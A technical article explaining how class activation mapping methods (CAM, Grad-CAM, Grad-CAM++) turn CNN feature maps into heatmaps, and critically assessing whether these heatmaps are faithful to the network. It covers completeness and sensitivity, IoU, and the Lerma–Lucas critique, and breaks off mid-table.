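# Faithfulness of feature-map-based attribution methods for convolutional neural networks

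## How a convolutional network's feature maps become a heatmap

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model for data that lie on a grid. It is best known for image classification, where it takes in a photograph and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "tiger cat" or "remote control". Each score depends on millions of learned numbers and doesn't show which part of the photograph mattered. Feature-map-based attribution methods try to show this using feature maps, the stacks of small grids that the network computes on its way to the scores. They weight each map by its importance for one class, add the maps up, and lay the sum over the photograph as a heatmap. These methods are called class activation mapping, or CAM, after the first of them. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, found 57 papers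 since 2016 that propose or analyse such a method, excluding the many that only use one. Anyone who relies on these heatmaps needs to know whether the network used the regions they highlight.

### From an image to class scores

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of learned weights. Each filter slides across the grids, and at every position the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. For a 3×3 filter $K$ passing over $C$ input grids $X$, the response at position $(i,j)$ is

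$$A_{ij} = b + \sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1} K_{c,u,v}\,X_{c,\,i+u,\,j+v}$$

where $b$ is a learned constant. (Strictly this is cross-correlation. Belmekki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Map Similarity Reduction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that the standard software libraries compute it under the name of convolution.) The grid of responses from one filter is a feature map. Because the same weights apply everywhere, a filter that responds to vertical edges responds to them wherever they lie, and its map records where that was. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 maps, which become the input grids of the next layer.

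Two simpler operations come between the convolutions. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces every negative response with zero. Without a nonlinear operation like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear function. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block, which halves the width and height of every map.

Two networks appear often in the attribution literature. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) described the VGG family, whose 16-layer version shrinks its feature maps only by pooling. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, which shrinks its maps mostly with filters that move two cells at a time. Both networks take a 224×224 image.

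| Grid size | Maps in VGG-16 | Maps in ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 64 | – |
| 112×112 | 128 | 64 |
| 56×56 | 256 | 256 |
| 28×28 | 512 | 512 |
| 14×14 | 512 (last convolutional layer) | 1,024 |
| 7×7 | 512 (after a final pooling) | 2,048 (last convolutional layer) |

The layer whose maps go into the heatmap is the target layer, and everything between it and the class scores is the head. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 have very different heads. VGG-16 pools its maps down to 7×7 and passes all 25,088 values to a fully connected layer of 4,096 units, each of which computes its own weighted sum of those values. Two more fully connected layers follow, the first with 4,096 units and the second with one unit for each of the 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 uses global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean, and a single linear layer turns the 2,048 means into 1,000 class scores.

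The network computes a raw class score, $S_c$, for each class $c$, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c}/\sum_{c'} e^{S_{c'}}$. Most attribution methods explain the score rather than the probability, because the probability of one class can rise just because the scores of the others fall (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, 2013). But *Score-CAM* (2019), which finds its weights by masking the image, uses probabilities, since with raw scores its heatmap for "tiger cat" also covered a dog in the same picture.

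The gradient gives, for each number in the image or in a feature map, the rate at which the class score would change if that number alone changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all of these rates. Near a particular image $I_0$, the score is roughly a linear function of the image, $S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b$, where $w$ is the gradient at $I_0$. This approximation is good for small changes to the image but may be poor for large ones, such as blacking out half of a dog.

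### What can receive the credit

An attribution divides the credit for one output among parts of the input, or among things the network computed from the input. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) defines the task as giving each pixel a relevance between 0 and 1 for its contribution to the class score, which cannot represent evidence against the class. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A-FMI*, use a looser requirement that allows negative scores. Each unit's value is multiplied by its attribution score, and the sum of these products should be close to the network's output. They sort methods by whether the unit is a pixel, a region or a feature map.

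The obvious place to measure the gradient is at the pixels, as Simonyan and colleagues did. They took the largest gradient magnitude across the three colour channels at each pixel, which produced a finely detailed map after one backward pass. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, compare such maps to white noise and say that in practice they don't distinguish between classes. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that a refined pixel-gradient method gave nearly the same map for a photograph of a cat and a dog whether they asked about the cat or the dog.

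To test a region of the image, the experimenter covers that patch and measures how the score changes. This is more direct, but each patch needs its own run through the network, the result depends on how the image is divided, and the separate effects may not add up to the score. The covered patch must also be replaced with a reference, which is an input or activation that stands for "no information". Zhang and colleagues use a black image, reasoning that any image that scores close to zero will serve.

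When attribution is done by feature map, each filter's whole grid of responses gets a single score. The map itself supplies the location, since the places where the filter responded strongly get most of that map's credit.

Zhang and colleagues argue for attributing the output to feature maps rather than pixels because each unit should carry information that the other units don't. Neighbouring pixels are too alike to do this. If two units always have the same value $x$, then $3x + 0x$ and $1x + 2x$ fit the output equally well, so the split of credit between them is arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues say that feature maps have only subtle correlations.

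That last claim looks weak. One of the two works they cite for it, *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (Shang, Sohn and colleagues, 2016), mainly observes that filters in the lower layers form pairs of opposite phase. The claim is about the later layers, and such pairs are, if anything, evidence of dependence. *GhostNet* (2019) reports that a small filter could reproduce one map from a similar one with very little error. More relevantly, *FD-CAM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) found groups of very similar maps in VGG-16's target layer that respond to the same parts of the image. Switching off one map may hardly change the score, because the rest of its group still carries the signal, so FD-CAM switches off the most similar 5% together.

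Some of the other evidence is less direct. Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada (2019), in *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks*, found more redundancy in deeper VGG networks, but they compared filter weights, and Belmekki and colleagues show that filters with unrelated weights can still produce similar maps. Similar maps may also serve different functions. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives examples in which filters with similar responses receive different relevance, and suggests that the network uses these filters to make fine distinctions. Feature maps may well be less redundant than pixels, but they are far from independent.

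A second reason is that the heatmaps are compact. Zhang and colleagues show a photograph of a dogsled in which the highest-scoring tenth of pixels, under pixel-level methods, includes snow and a person. They treat this as a loss of focus, but a network could recognise dogsleds partly by the snow. Compactness makes a heatmap easier to read but no more likely to be right, because a 14×14 grid stretched over a photograph tends to give smooth blobs whatever the network did.

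The most straightforward reason to use feature maps is that they require less computation, at least compared with using image regions. Selvaraju and colleagues' method needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, which they estimate is at most about a tenth of the computation needed to cover patches of the image. But the saving depends on how a method finds its weights. Score-CAM runs the network once for every feature map, and Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, measured it as about eight times slower than the gradient-based methods.

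### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) noticed in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* that a network ending in global average pooling and one linear layer already contains the weights needed to combine its feature maps into a heatmap, so they don't have to be estimated.

Let the target layer have feature maps $A^1, \dots, A^K$, each with $Z$ cells, and let $w_k^c$ be the linear layer's weight from map $k$ to class $c$. The head averages each map and adds up the averages with these weights:

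$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right)$$

The weight $w_k^c$ doesn't depend on position, so it can move inside the sum over cells, and the two sums can swap places:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}}_{M_c(i,j)}$$

The inner sum $M_c(i,j)$ is the class activation map. It has one value for each cell, and the average of those values is the class score. (Zhou and colleagues write sums where this has means, which changes only a constant factor. They also set the linear layer's constant term to zero, having found that it made little or no difference to accuracy. In a network that keeps the term, the map accounts for the score minus that constant.)

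Suppose a network has two feature maps on a 2×2 grid. The first has a 4 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere, and its weight for the class is 3. The second has a 2 in both bottom cells and zeros above, and its weight is −1. Each map averages 1, so the class score is 3 − 1 = 2. Adding the weighted maps gives the class activation map, which has 12 in the top left, 0 in the top right and −2 in both bottom cells. These values also average 2.

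This attribution is exact, since $M_c(i,j)/Z$ is the amount that cell $(i,j)$ added to the score. One weight per map is enough because average pooling treats every position alike, so the head has only one weight per map. The attribution is exact only for cells, however. Each cell of the target layer depends on a patch of the image much wider than the square it covers, so its contribution can't be assigned exactly to the pixels beneath it.

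### The recipe that later methods share

Later methods keep the weighted sum and change how they get the weights. Eshghi and colleagues write the common form as $L^c = h\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$, where $\alpha_k^c$ is the map weight and $h$ is usually ReLU. In practice it goes like this:

1. Choose a target layer, nearly always the last convolutional one. Selvaraju and colleagues expect it to offer the best compromise, since deeper layers respond to more meaningful patterns such as object parts, while fully connected layers lose the spatial layout.
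2. Compute a map weight for every feature map. CAM reads it off the linear layer. Grad-CAM averages a gradient, and other methods mask the image or remove maps and measure what happens to the output.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results, cell by cell.
4. Apply ReLU to the sum, so that only evidence for the class remains. The original CAM had no such step. Selvaraju and colleagues added it on the grounds that negative cells probably belong to other classes, and found that without it the maps sometimes spilled over onto other objects.
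5. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, usually by interpolating smoothly between cells.

The choice of layer limits the heatmap's resolution, however the feature maps are weighted. As Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out, the heatmap has one value per cell and can't resolve anything smaller. On ResNet-50's 7×7 grid, each cell covers a 32×32-pixel square of the image, which may be large enough to contain a small tumour or a line of text.

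Steps 4 and 5 discard information. In the toy case, ReLU sets the two cells of −2 to zero, which raises the map's average from 2, the class score, to 3. Rescaling then turns the maximum of 12 into 1. It would do the same to a maximum of 0.12, so a class to which the network assigns almost no probability can have a heatmap as bright as the top class's. Even for CAM, then, the exact result holds only for the map before these two steps, and the values in the displayed heatmap no longer average to the class score.

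### Why CAM needed extending, and what people want from it

The derivation works for ResNet-50 without modification. It fails for VGG-16, where two layers of 4,096 units and their ReLUs lie between the maps and the scores, so no single number $w_k^c$ connects a map to a class. To solve this, Zhou and colleagues replaced VGG's fully connected layers with a new convolutional layer followed by global average pooling and a linear layer, then trained the resulting network further on 1.3 million images.

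Zhou and colleagues describe the usual loss of accuracy as 1–2%, which slightly understates the losses in their table. The top-guess error rate rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG, from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet, and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, an older network that needed two extra convolutional layers to bring the error down to 44.9%. Selvaraju and colleagues add that the required head may not suit other tasks, such as writing captions or answering questions about an image.

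The heatmap describes the rebuilt network, not the original, which is a worse problem for faithfulness than lost accuracy. A hospital that wants to know why its existing classifier flagged a scan would get an answer about a different classifier. Avoiding this requires map weights that work with any head and can be computed without changing the network. Grad-CAM was the first method to provide such weights using gradients.

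People use the heatmaps to locate objects without training on hand-drawn boxes, and to check what a classifier relies on. To locate objects, Zhou and colleagues kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. With some tuning of how they picked boxes, they got a localisation error of 37.1% on a standard test, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained on boxes. As examples of what a classifier might rely on, Draelos and Carin mention models that recognised horses by a copyright watermark and pneumonia by metal tokens in the X-ray image. Both clues can work well on the data at hand and fail everywhere else, and measuring accuracy on similar data won't reveal that a model relies on them.

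Locating an object and checking a classifier call for different heatmaps. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, the map for "hen" highlights the bird's head. That is a defect if the goal is to draw a box around the hen, but it may be exactly what someone checking the classifier needs to see. The conflict is sharper with the horse classifier, because the correct heatmap highlights the watermark. A neat heatmap of the horse would look better to almost everyone, but it would hide the classifier's fault.

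## What a faithful heatmap must satisfy

A heatmap is faithful if it matches what the network computed, and plausible if it matches what people expect. For the horse classifier, a heatmap that highlights the watermark is faithful, while one that outlines the horse is merely plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by looking at an explanation whether it matched the network's computation would already understand the network and wouldn't need the explanation.

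They also warn against judging an explanation by how much it helps its users. Suppose a system highlights random meaningful words when a text classifier is right, and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the classifier when they saw highlighted punctuation, and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer.

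*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, has a more concrete definition, under which the heatmap should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. But "influence" can mean either how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, or how much of the output the input contributes. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of two investments that grow to a total of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. An extra dollar earns far more in the second investment. But if someone put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first produced 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars. CAM measures contributions, and so do most of the criteria below.

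### The criteria

Suppose a method assigns credit $r_i$ to each feature $x_i$, which may be a pixel, a cell or a whole feature map. Let $S(x)$ be the class score, $x'$ the reference, and $x_{\setminus i}$ the input with feature $i$ set to its reference value.

| Criterion | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The credits add up to the score minus its value at the reference | $\sum_i r_i = S(x) - S(x')$ |
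| Sensitivity | Each credit equals the change in score on removing that feature | $r_i = S(x) - S(x_{\setminus i})$ |
| Null-feature property | A feature that can never change the score gets no credit | $r_i = 0$ if $S(x) = S(x_{\setminus i})$ for every $x$ |
| Implementation invariance | Networks $m_1$ and $m_2$ with the same scores for every input get the same credits | $r(x; m_1) = r(x; m_2)$ |
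| Continuity | Nearly identical inputs with nearly identical scores get nearly identical credits | $r(x + \varepsilon) \approx r(x)$ |
| Class discrimination | Classes for which the network uses different evidence get different heatmaps | $r^{c}(x) \neq r^{c'}(x)$ |

Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, apply completeness and sensitivity to feature maps. They call completeness "conservation" and leave out the score at the reference. The two requirements then become

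$$S_c(A) = \sum_{i,j}\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}, \qquad S_c(A) - S_c(A_{\setminus k}) = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The cells of the heatmap must add up to the class score, and each feature map's share of that total must equal the drop in score when that map is set to zero. Both conditions involve only sums over all the cells, so neither restricts how the score is distributed across the image. A method could satisfy both exactly and still highlight regions that had no effect on the score.

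"Sensitivity" has different meanings in other papers. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require only that if the input and the reference differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets nonzero credit. They say this follows from completeness, and it does if features at their reference value get no credit. They also call the null-feature property "Sensitivity(b)".

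Sundararajan and colleagues want implementation invariance because training can arrive at different parameters for the same function, for reasons unrelated to the task. Fu and colleagues say that gradient-based CAM methods violate it because their heatmaps depend on the choice of layer. This could happen, for example, if we added a convolutional layer to a ResNet-50, just before global average pooling, that moved every map one cell to the right and wrapped the last column round to the left. Every map would keep its mean, so every class score would stay the same for every image. But the CAM heatmap at the new last layer would also move one cell, or 32 pixels, although its cells would still average to the class score.

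One objection is that two networks can reach the same answers in different ways, and a method that looks inside the network ought to reflect the difference. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "same predictions, same reasoning" as an assumption behind some tests rather than an established fact. The objection seems fair in general, but it doesn't justify the shifted heatmap, which highlights the wrong part of the photograph.

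Fu and colleagues also say that gradient-based CAM methods violate continuity, because a deep network's gradients can change abruptly between nearly identical images. This is a concern for VGG-16, whose head contains ReLUs that switch on and off. It can't be right for ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, where the gradient of the score with respect to each cell is the constant $w_k^c/Z$, so the weighted sum changes only as much as the maps do.

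Class discrimination requires heatmaps for two classes to differ only where the network uses different evidence for them. If a network recognises both cats and dogs partly by the sofa, both heatmaps should highlight the sofa. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) uses an image of a cat and a dog to produce heatmaps for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid and the class the network ranks as least likely, and says that a good method should avoid highlighting either animal. That sounds reasonable, but it relies on an expectation about what evidence the network uses, which could be wrong.

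Zhang and colleagues use two broader terms in *A-FMI*. An explanation has local faithfulness if it corresponds to the network's predictions for images close to the one in question, and global faithfulness if it identifies the features that matter for a class in general. Their formula for local faithfulness, $\sum_{i,j} L^c_{ij} \approx S_c(x)$, is approximate completeness at a single image, so it leaves out the nearby images. (Ancona and colleagues use the same words differently: the return on an extra dollar is a local attribution, and each investment's contribution is a global one.)

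To test both kinds, Zhang and colleagues averaged their map weights over the training images of each class, then assigned each new image to the class with the most similar average weights. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this gave the right class 88.4% of the time. This is weak evidence of faithfulness because they computed each image's weights for its correct class, so the weights already contained information about the answer. In ResNet-50, a class has the same map weights for every image, so the test would give about 100% accuracy whatever the images showed.

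### Where the criteria come apart

The score $s = 2x_1 + 0x_2$ is 6 at the input (3, 5) and 0 at the reference (0, 0). Credits of (3, 3) are complete, but they violate the null-feature property by giving half the credit to $x_2$, which can't affect the score. Using the gradient, (2, 0), as the credits satisfies the null-feature property but not completeness. Credits of (6, 0) satisfy both. A method can therefore have either property without the other.

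Sensitivity, by contrast, implies the null-feature property, because removing a feature that never matters changes nothing. For a linear score like this one with a zero reference, it also implies completeness. When features interact, however, sensitivity and completeness can contradict each other. If the score is the smaller of two features with values 1 and 3, the score is 1, and removing either feature lowers it to 0. Sensitivity then requires a credit of 1 for each feature, but completeness requires the credits to sum to 1. If the score is instead the larger of two features that both equal 1, removing either one alone changes nothing, so sensitivity gives both features zero credit and the credits don't account for the score. Groups of similar feature maps in VGG-16 cause much the same problem.

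Ancona and colleagues treated the two criteria as special cases of a property they called "sensitivity-n". A method satisfies it if, for every set of $n$ features, the credits in the set add up to the change in score from removing the whole set. Sensitivity is the case $n = 1$, and completeness is the case where $n$ is the total number of features. They proved that the five methods they studied satisfy sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the network behaves linearly. This is because one number per feature can't describe how features act together.

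The criteria also leave some choices open. For the smaller-of-two score at (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues' method, integrated gradients, gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input, and $x_1$ is the smaller value all the way along. The Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order of adding the features, gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ half the credit each. Both answers are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one seems "somewhat subjective".

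In practice, researchers measure how far a method falls short of these requirements. Fu and colleagues found that on VGG-16, the sum of the cells in a Grad-CAM heatmap differed from the class score by 30% on average. The average difference was 5% for XGrad-CAM, which they designed to satisfy completeness and sensitivity as nearly as possible.

### What completeness doesn't guarantee

Even exact completeness reveals little about how a network would respond to a change in its input. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear, meaning that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. A user might want to infer from these credits how the score behaves as one feature varies around its current value, for instance whether it changes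 at all. They proved that for flexible enough networks, no rule for doing this can guarantee better results than random guessing.

Even with a single feature, a heatmap can satisfy completeness without showing how sensitive the score is to small changes in that feature. Completeness fixes the feature's credit at $S(x) - S(x')$, which depends only on the scores at the input $x$ and the reference $x'$. Suppose the score rises from 1 at the reference to 5, then falls and is passing through 1 at the input. The credit is zero, although a small change in the feature would change the score a lot. If the score instead rises early and then stays flat, the credit is large, although a small change in the feature would leave the score the same.

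Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on three image datasets, and all five methods, including plain gradients, did about as well as guessing. They tested individual pixels, however, so the result may not carry over to the large regions that CAM methods highlight. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models. In ResNet-50 the class score is a linear function of the last layer's cells, so CAM's credits show how the score would respond to a change in a cell. The score isn't a linear function of the pixels, so the exemption doesn't extend to them.

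Completeness can also rule out other desirable properties. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of its input space, and it would be convenient if a heatmap depended only on the linear function for that region. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that such a heatmap can't be complete in general, because each linear function has both weights and a constant term, and a heatmap with one value per input can't represent both. Networks without constant terms are an exception.

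### Why overlap with the object is the wrong test

Many papers score heatmaps by intersection over union, or IoU. If $H$ is the set of highlighted pixels and $O$ is the set of pixels in the object's outline, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap O|}{|H \cup O|}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Draelos and Carin argue that nobody should use IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct. A network may recognise trains by the rails or boats by the water. A truthful heatmap then highlights the rails and gets an IoU near zero, while a heatmap that wrongly highlights the train scores well. Drawing better outlines won't help, because the right comparison is with the places the network used, and people can't draw those by hand.

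Their experiments support the argument. They used networks for which they had proved that their own method, HiResCAM, matches how the network calculates the class score, cell by cell. On a standard set of photographs with outlined objects, Grad-CAM still had the higher average IoU, at 31.8% against 29.1% on one network and 29.4% against 28.9% on the other. In 18 of 20 classes, people shown pairs of heatmaps from the first network more often judged Grad-CAM's to be more focused on the object. Grad-CAM therefore did better on both IoU and human judgement, even though it matched the network's calculation less well.

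Draelos and Carin do see a use for IoU when a method is known to be faithful: they say a low IoU then indicates that the network relies on the background or on other objects. But a heatmap of just the hen's head would also get a low IoU, even though all the evidence lies on the hen. The share of the heatmap that falls inside the outline would be a better test for such reliance.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to classify brain tumours in MRI slices, then trained a second version with an added objective that rewards consistent Grad-CAM heatmaps across transformed copies of an image. With the added objective, the heatmap's brightest pixel fell inside the tumour in 36% of images, up from 27%. But of three removal tests of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse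 and one stayed the same. The changes in the removal tests were small, and the study used one dataset and one random seed, so it mainly shows that better localisation needn't bring a clear gain in faithfulness.

The same networks classified over 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, although the heatmap's brightest pixel fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. The heatmaps may be poor, or they may accurately show that the networks used areas outside the tumour. Earlier work had found that other parts of the slices in this dataset reveal the type of tumour.

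Papers on CAM methods still use localisation as evidence. Fu and colleagues call accurate localisation of the object "necessary" for an ideal method. Their localisation test was actually a removal test, in which they masked the brightest 20% of pixels and recorded the fall in the network's confidence. To measure class discrimination, they asked five people which object each heatmap highlighted, which is a test of plausibility. Cai complains that work on Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, two later variants, confuses the ability to locate objects with the ability to explain.

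Some newer work distinguishes localisation from faithfulness more carefully. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues still report IoU, but they call it a proxy and note that it penalises a faithful heatmap when the classifier uses the object's surroundings. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) reports localisation and faithfulness as separate results.

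### Proof or testing?

Draelos and Carin conclude that only a proof can establish that a method is faithful to a given type of network. The best argument for this is that faithfulness is hard to test. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every test they could think of failed to separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or the side effects of altering the image. If the score falls after someone blanks out a region the heatmap highlights, the region may have mattered, or the network may not have been trained on images with blank regions. A bad method can also score well on tests. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd method that can beat the best real methods on existing measures.

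Faithfulness has been proved in only a few cases. HiResCAM's guarantee covers the last convolutional layer of networks that end in a single linear layer, and Draelos and Carin know of no gradient-based method with a similar guarantee for every network. Any assessment of how well Grad-CAM describes VGG-16 must therefore rely on other evidence. A proof may also concern the wrong property. Integrated gradients provably satisfies completeness, but Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this can reveal little about how the network responds to changes.

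Jacovi and Goldberg think the standard is too strict. An explanation simplifies what the network does, so the two will always disagree on some inputs, and anyone who looks for a counterexample will probably find one. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, perhaps for a particular network and task or kind of input. A graded standard seems more useful to someone working with an existing classifier. However, they leave open how to measure the degree, and any measure based on altering images brings back the problem that Sundararajan and colleagues described.

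A successful test can also show less than it seems to. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the network's confidence fell about 2.6 times as fast when the researchers deleted pixels in Grad-CAM's order as when they deleted them at random. They took this to confirm that the highlighted region is the evidence the network relies on. The result does show that Grad-CAM's ranking was much better than chance across 200 images, but a good part of each highlighted region could still be irrelevant.

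A test can have a proven guarantee if the question is narrow enough. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark of ten pixels and ask whether changing those pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs of the network on randomly altered copies will detect such a dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This is practical for checking one suspected watermark but would be far too slow for a whole heatmap, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

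## Map weights computed from gradients

The gradient of the class score is the obvious source of map weights for any head other than CAM's. But this gradient has a value for every cell of a map, and these values must be reduced to a single weight. Grad-CAM takes their mean, while two later methods, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM, each take a different kind of weighted sum.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues run the image through the network, choose a class $c$, and pass a signal backward from the class scores, starting with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for every other. At the target layer, this gives the gradient $G^k_{ij} = \partial S_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ for each cell $(i,j)$ of each map $k$. The map weight is the mean gradient over the map's $Z$ cells, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative cells set to zero:

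$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} G^k_{ij}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a network has two maps on a 2×2 grid and a head more complicated than average pooling. The cells below are listed from top left to bottom right.

| | Activations | Gradients | Mean gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.3 |
| Map 2 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0, 0, −0.2, −0.2 | −0.1 |

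The weighted sum is 1.2 in the top left cell, 0 in the top right and −0.2 in both bottom cells. ReLU then sets the negative values to zero.

The mean gradient shows how the score would change if the filter's response rose slightly in every cell, including those where the response was zero. In the example, the gradient of 0.4 in the top right cell raises the first map's weight, although the map is zero there and that cell contributed nothing.

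Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as a "partial linearization" of the head. In VGG-16, the backward pass treats each ReLU in the fully connected layers as fixed on or off, so the gradient describes the head accurately only for changes too small to switch any of them. The gradient can be near zero for a response that the score depends on, if making that response slightly stronger or weaker would barely change the score.

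Grad-CAM had a localisation error of 56.5% on the original VGG-16 when only the network's top guess counted, compared with 57.2% for CAM on the rebuilt version. CAM did slightly better when the test allowed five guesses, with an error of 45.1% against 46.4% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM also works for any output that has a gradient, such as a word in a caption.

Selvaraju and colleagues give no derivation for using the mean gradient. When they used the largest gradient in each map instead, localisation error rose only from 59.7% to 60.0% (in a test using one crop per image, hence the higher baseline). So small a difference gives little reason to prefer the mean, and localisation is a poor guide to faithfulness anyway.

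### Grad-CAM++ and the fading of small objects

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) argue that Grad-CAM makes small objects fade because it averages the gradients over each feature map. Their example has three 80-cell feature maps, which respond to objects covering 15, 4 and 2 cells respectively. The activation and gradient are both 1 in those cells and 0 everywhere else, so all 21 active cells matter equally. But Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest object appears less than a seventh as bright as the largest.

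The complaint that the size of the object affects a map's weight is valid for some heads. It doesn't apply to global average pooling, because every cell of a map then has the same gradient, whether or not the filter responded there.

Their solution is to give each cell its own coefficient, $\beta^k_{ij}$, and to count only positive gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \beta^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

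Here $Y_c$ is some smooth increasing function of the class score. Dividing by the number of active cells would make all three weights in the example equal to 1. To find coefficients for real networks, they assume that the weighted maps add up to the output, $Y_c = \sum_k \alpha_k^c \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$. They substitute the formula for the weights, leave out the ReLU, and differentiate twice with respect to one cell while treating the coefficients as constants. Solving for the coefficient gives

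$$\beta^k_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\dfrac{\partial^2 Y_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

Second and third derivatives are expensive to compute. In a ReLU network they are also zero almost everywhere, because the class score is piecewise linear, so using $Y_c = S_c$ would give 0/0. The shortcut is to set $Y_c = e^{S_c}$. The second and third derivatives are then $e^{S_c}$ times the square and cube of the ordinary gradient, and the exponential cancels:

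$$\beta^k_{ij} = \frac{(G^k_{ij})^2}{2(G^k_{ij})^2 + (G^k_{ij})^3\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}} = \frac{1}{2 + G^k_{ij}\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}$$

One ordinary backward pass is therefore enough. (Where the gradient is zero, the coefficient is set to zero.)

### What is left of Grad-CAM++

The derivation of the Grad-CAM++ coefficients is flawed. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, point out that its starting assumption gives only one equation per class but has an unknown coefficient for every cell of every map. For VGG-16's last convolutional layer, that means one equation in about 100,000 unknowns, which has infinitely many solutions.

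The derivation gets a single answer only by treating the coefficients as constants, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides to get $\alpha = 2x$, when the answer is $\alpha = x$. Even if the coefficients were constant, the differentiation would leave out terms for how a change in one cell affects the gradients at other cells. The exponential is also arbitrary. Using $e^{\lambda S_c}$ for any positive $\lambda$ would be just as legitimate, but it would multiply the last term in the denominator by $\lambda$ and so change the coefficients.

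On VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ gives nearly the same heatmap as averaging the positive gradients, a method Lerma and Lucas call Grad-CAM⁺. They found that the product $G^k_{ij}\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}$ is usually small compared with 2. For a sample image, most values lay between −0.2 and 0.15. The Grad-CAM++ coefficients are therefore all close to 1/2, a result that held across 10,000 photographs, and this constant factor disappears when the heatmap is rescaled.

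This also undoes the correction for small objects, which we can see by applying the practical formula to the original example. The table gives each map's weight relative to the first map's.

| Active cells | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++, gradients of 1 | Grad-CAM++, gradients of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
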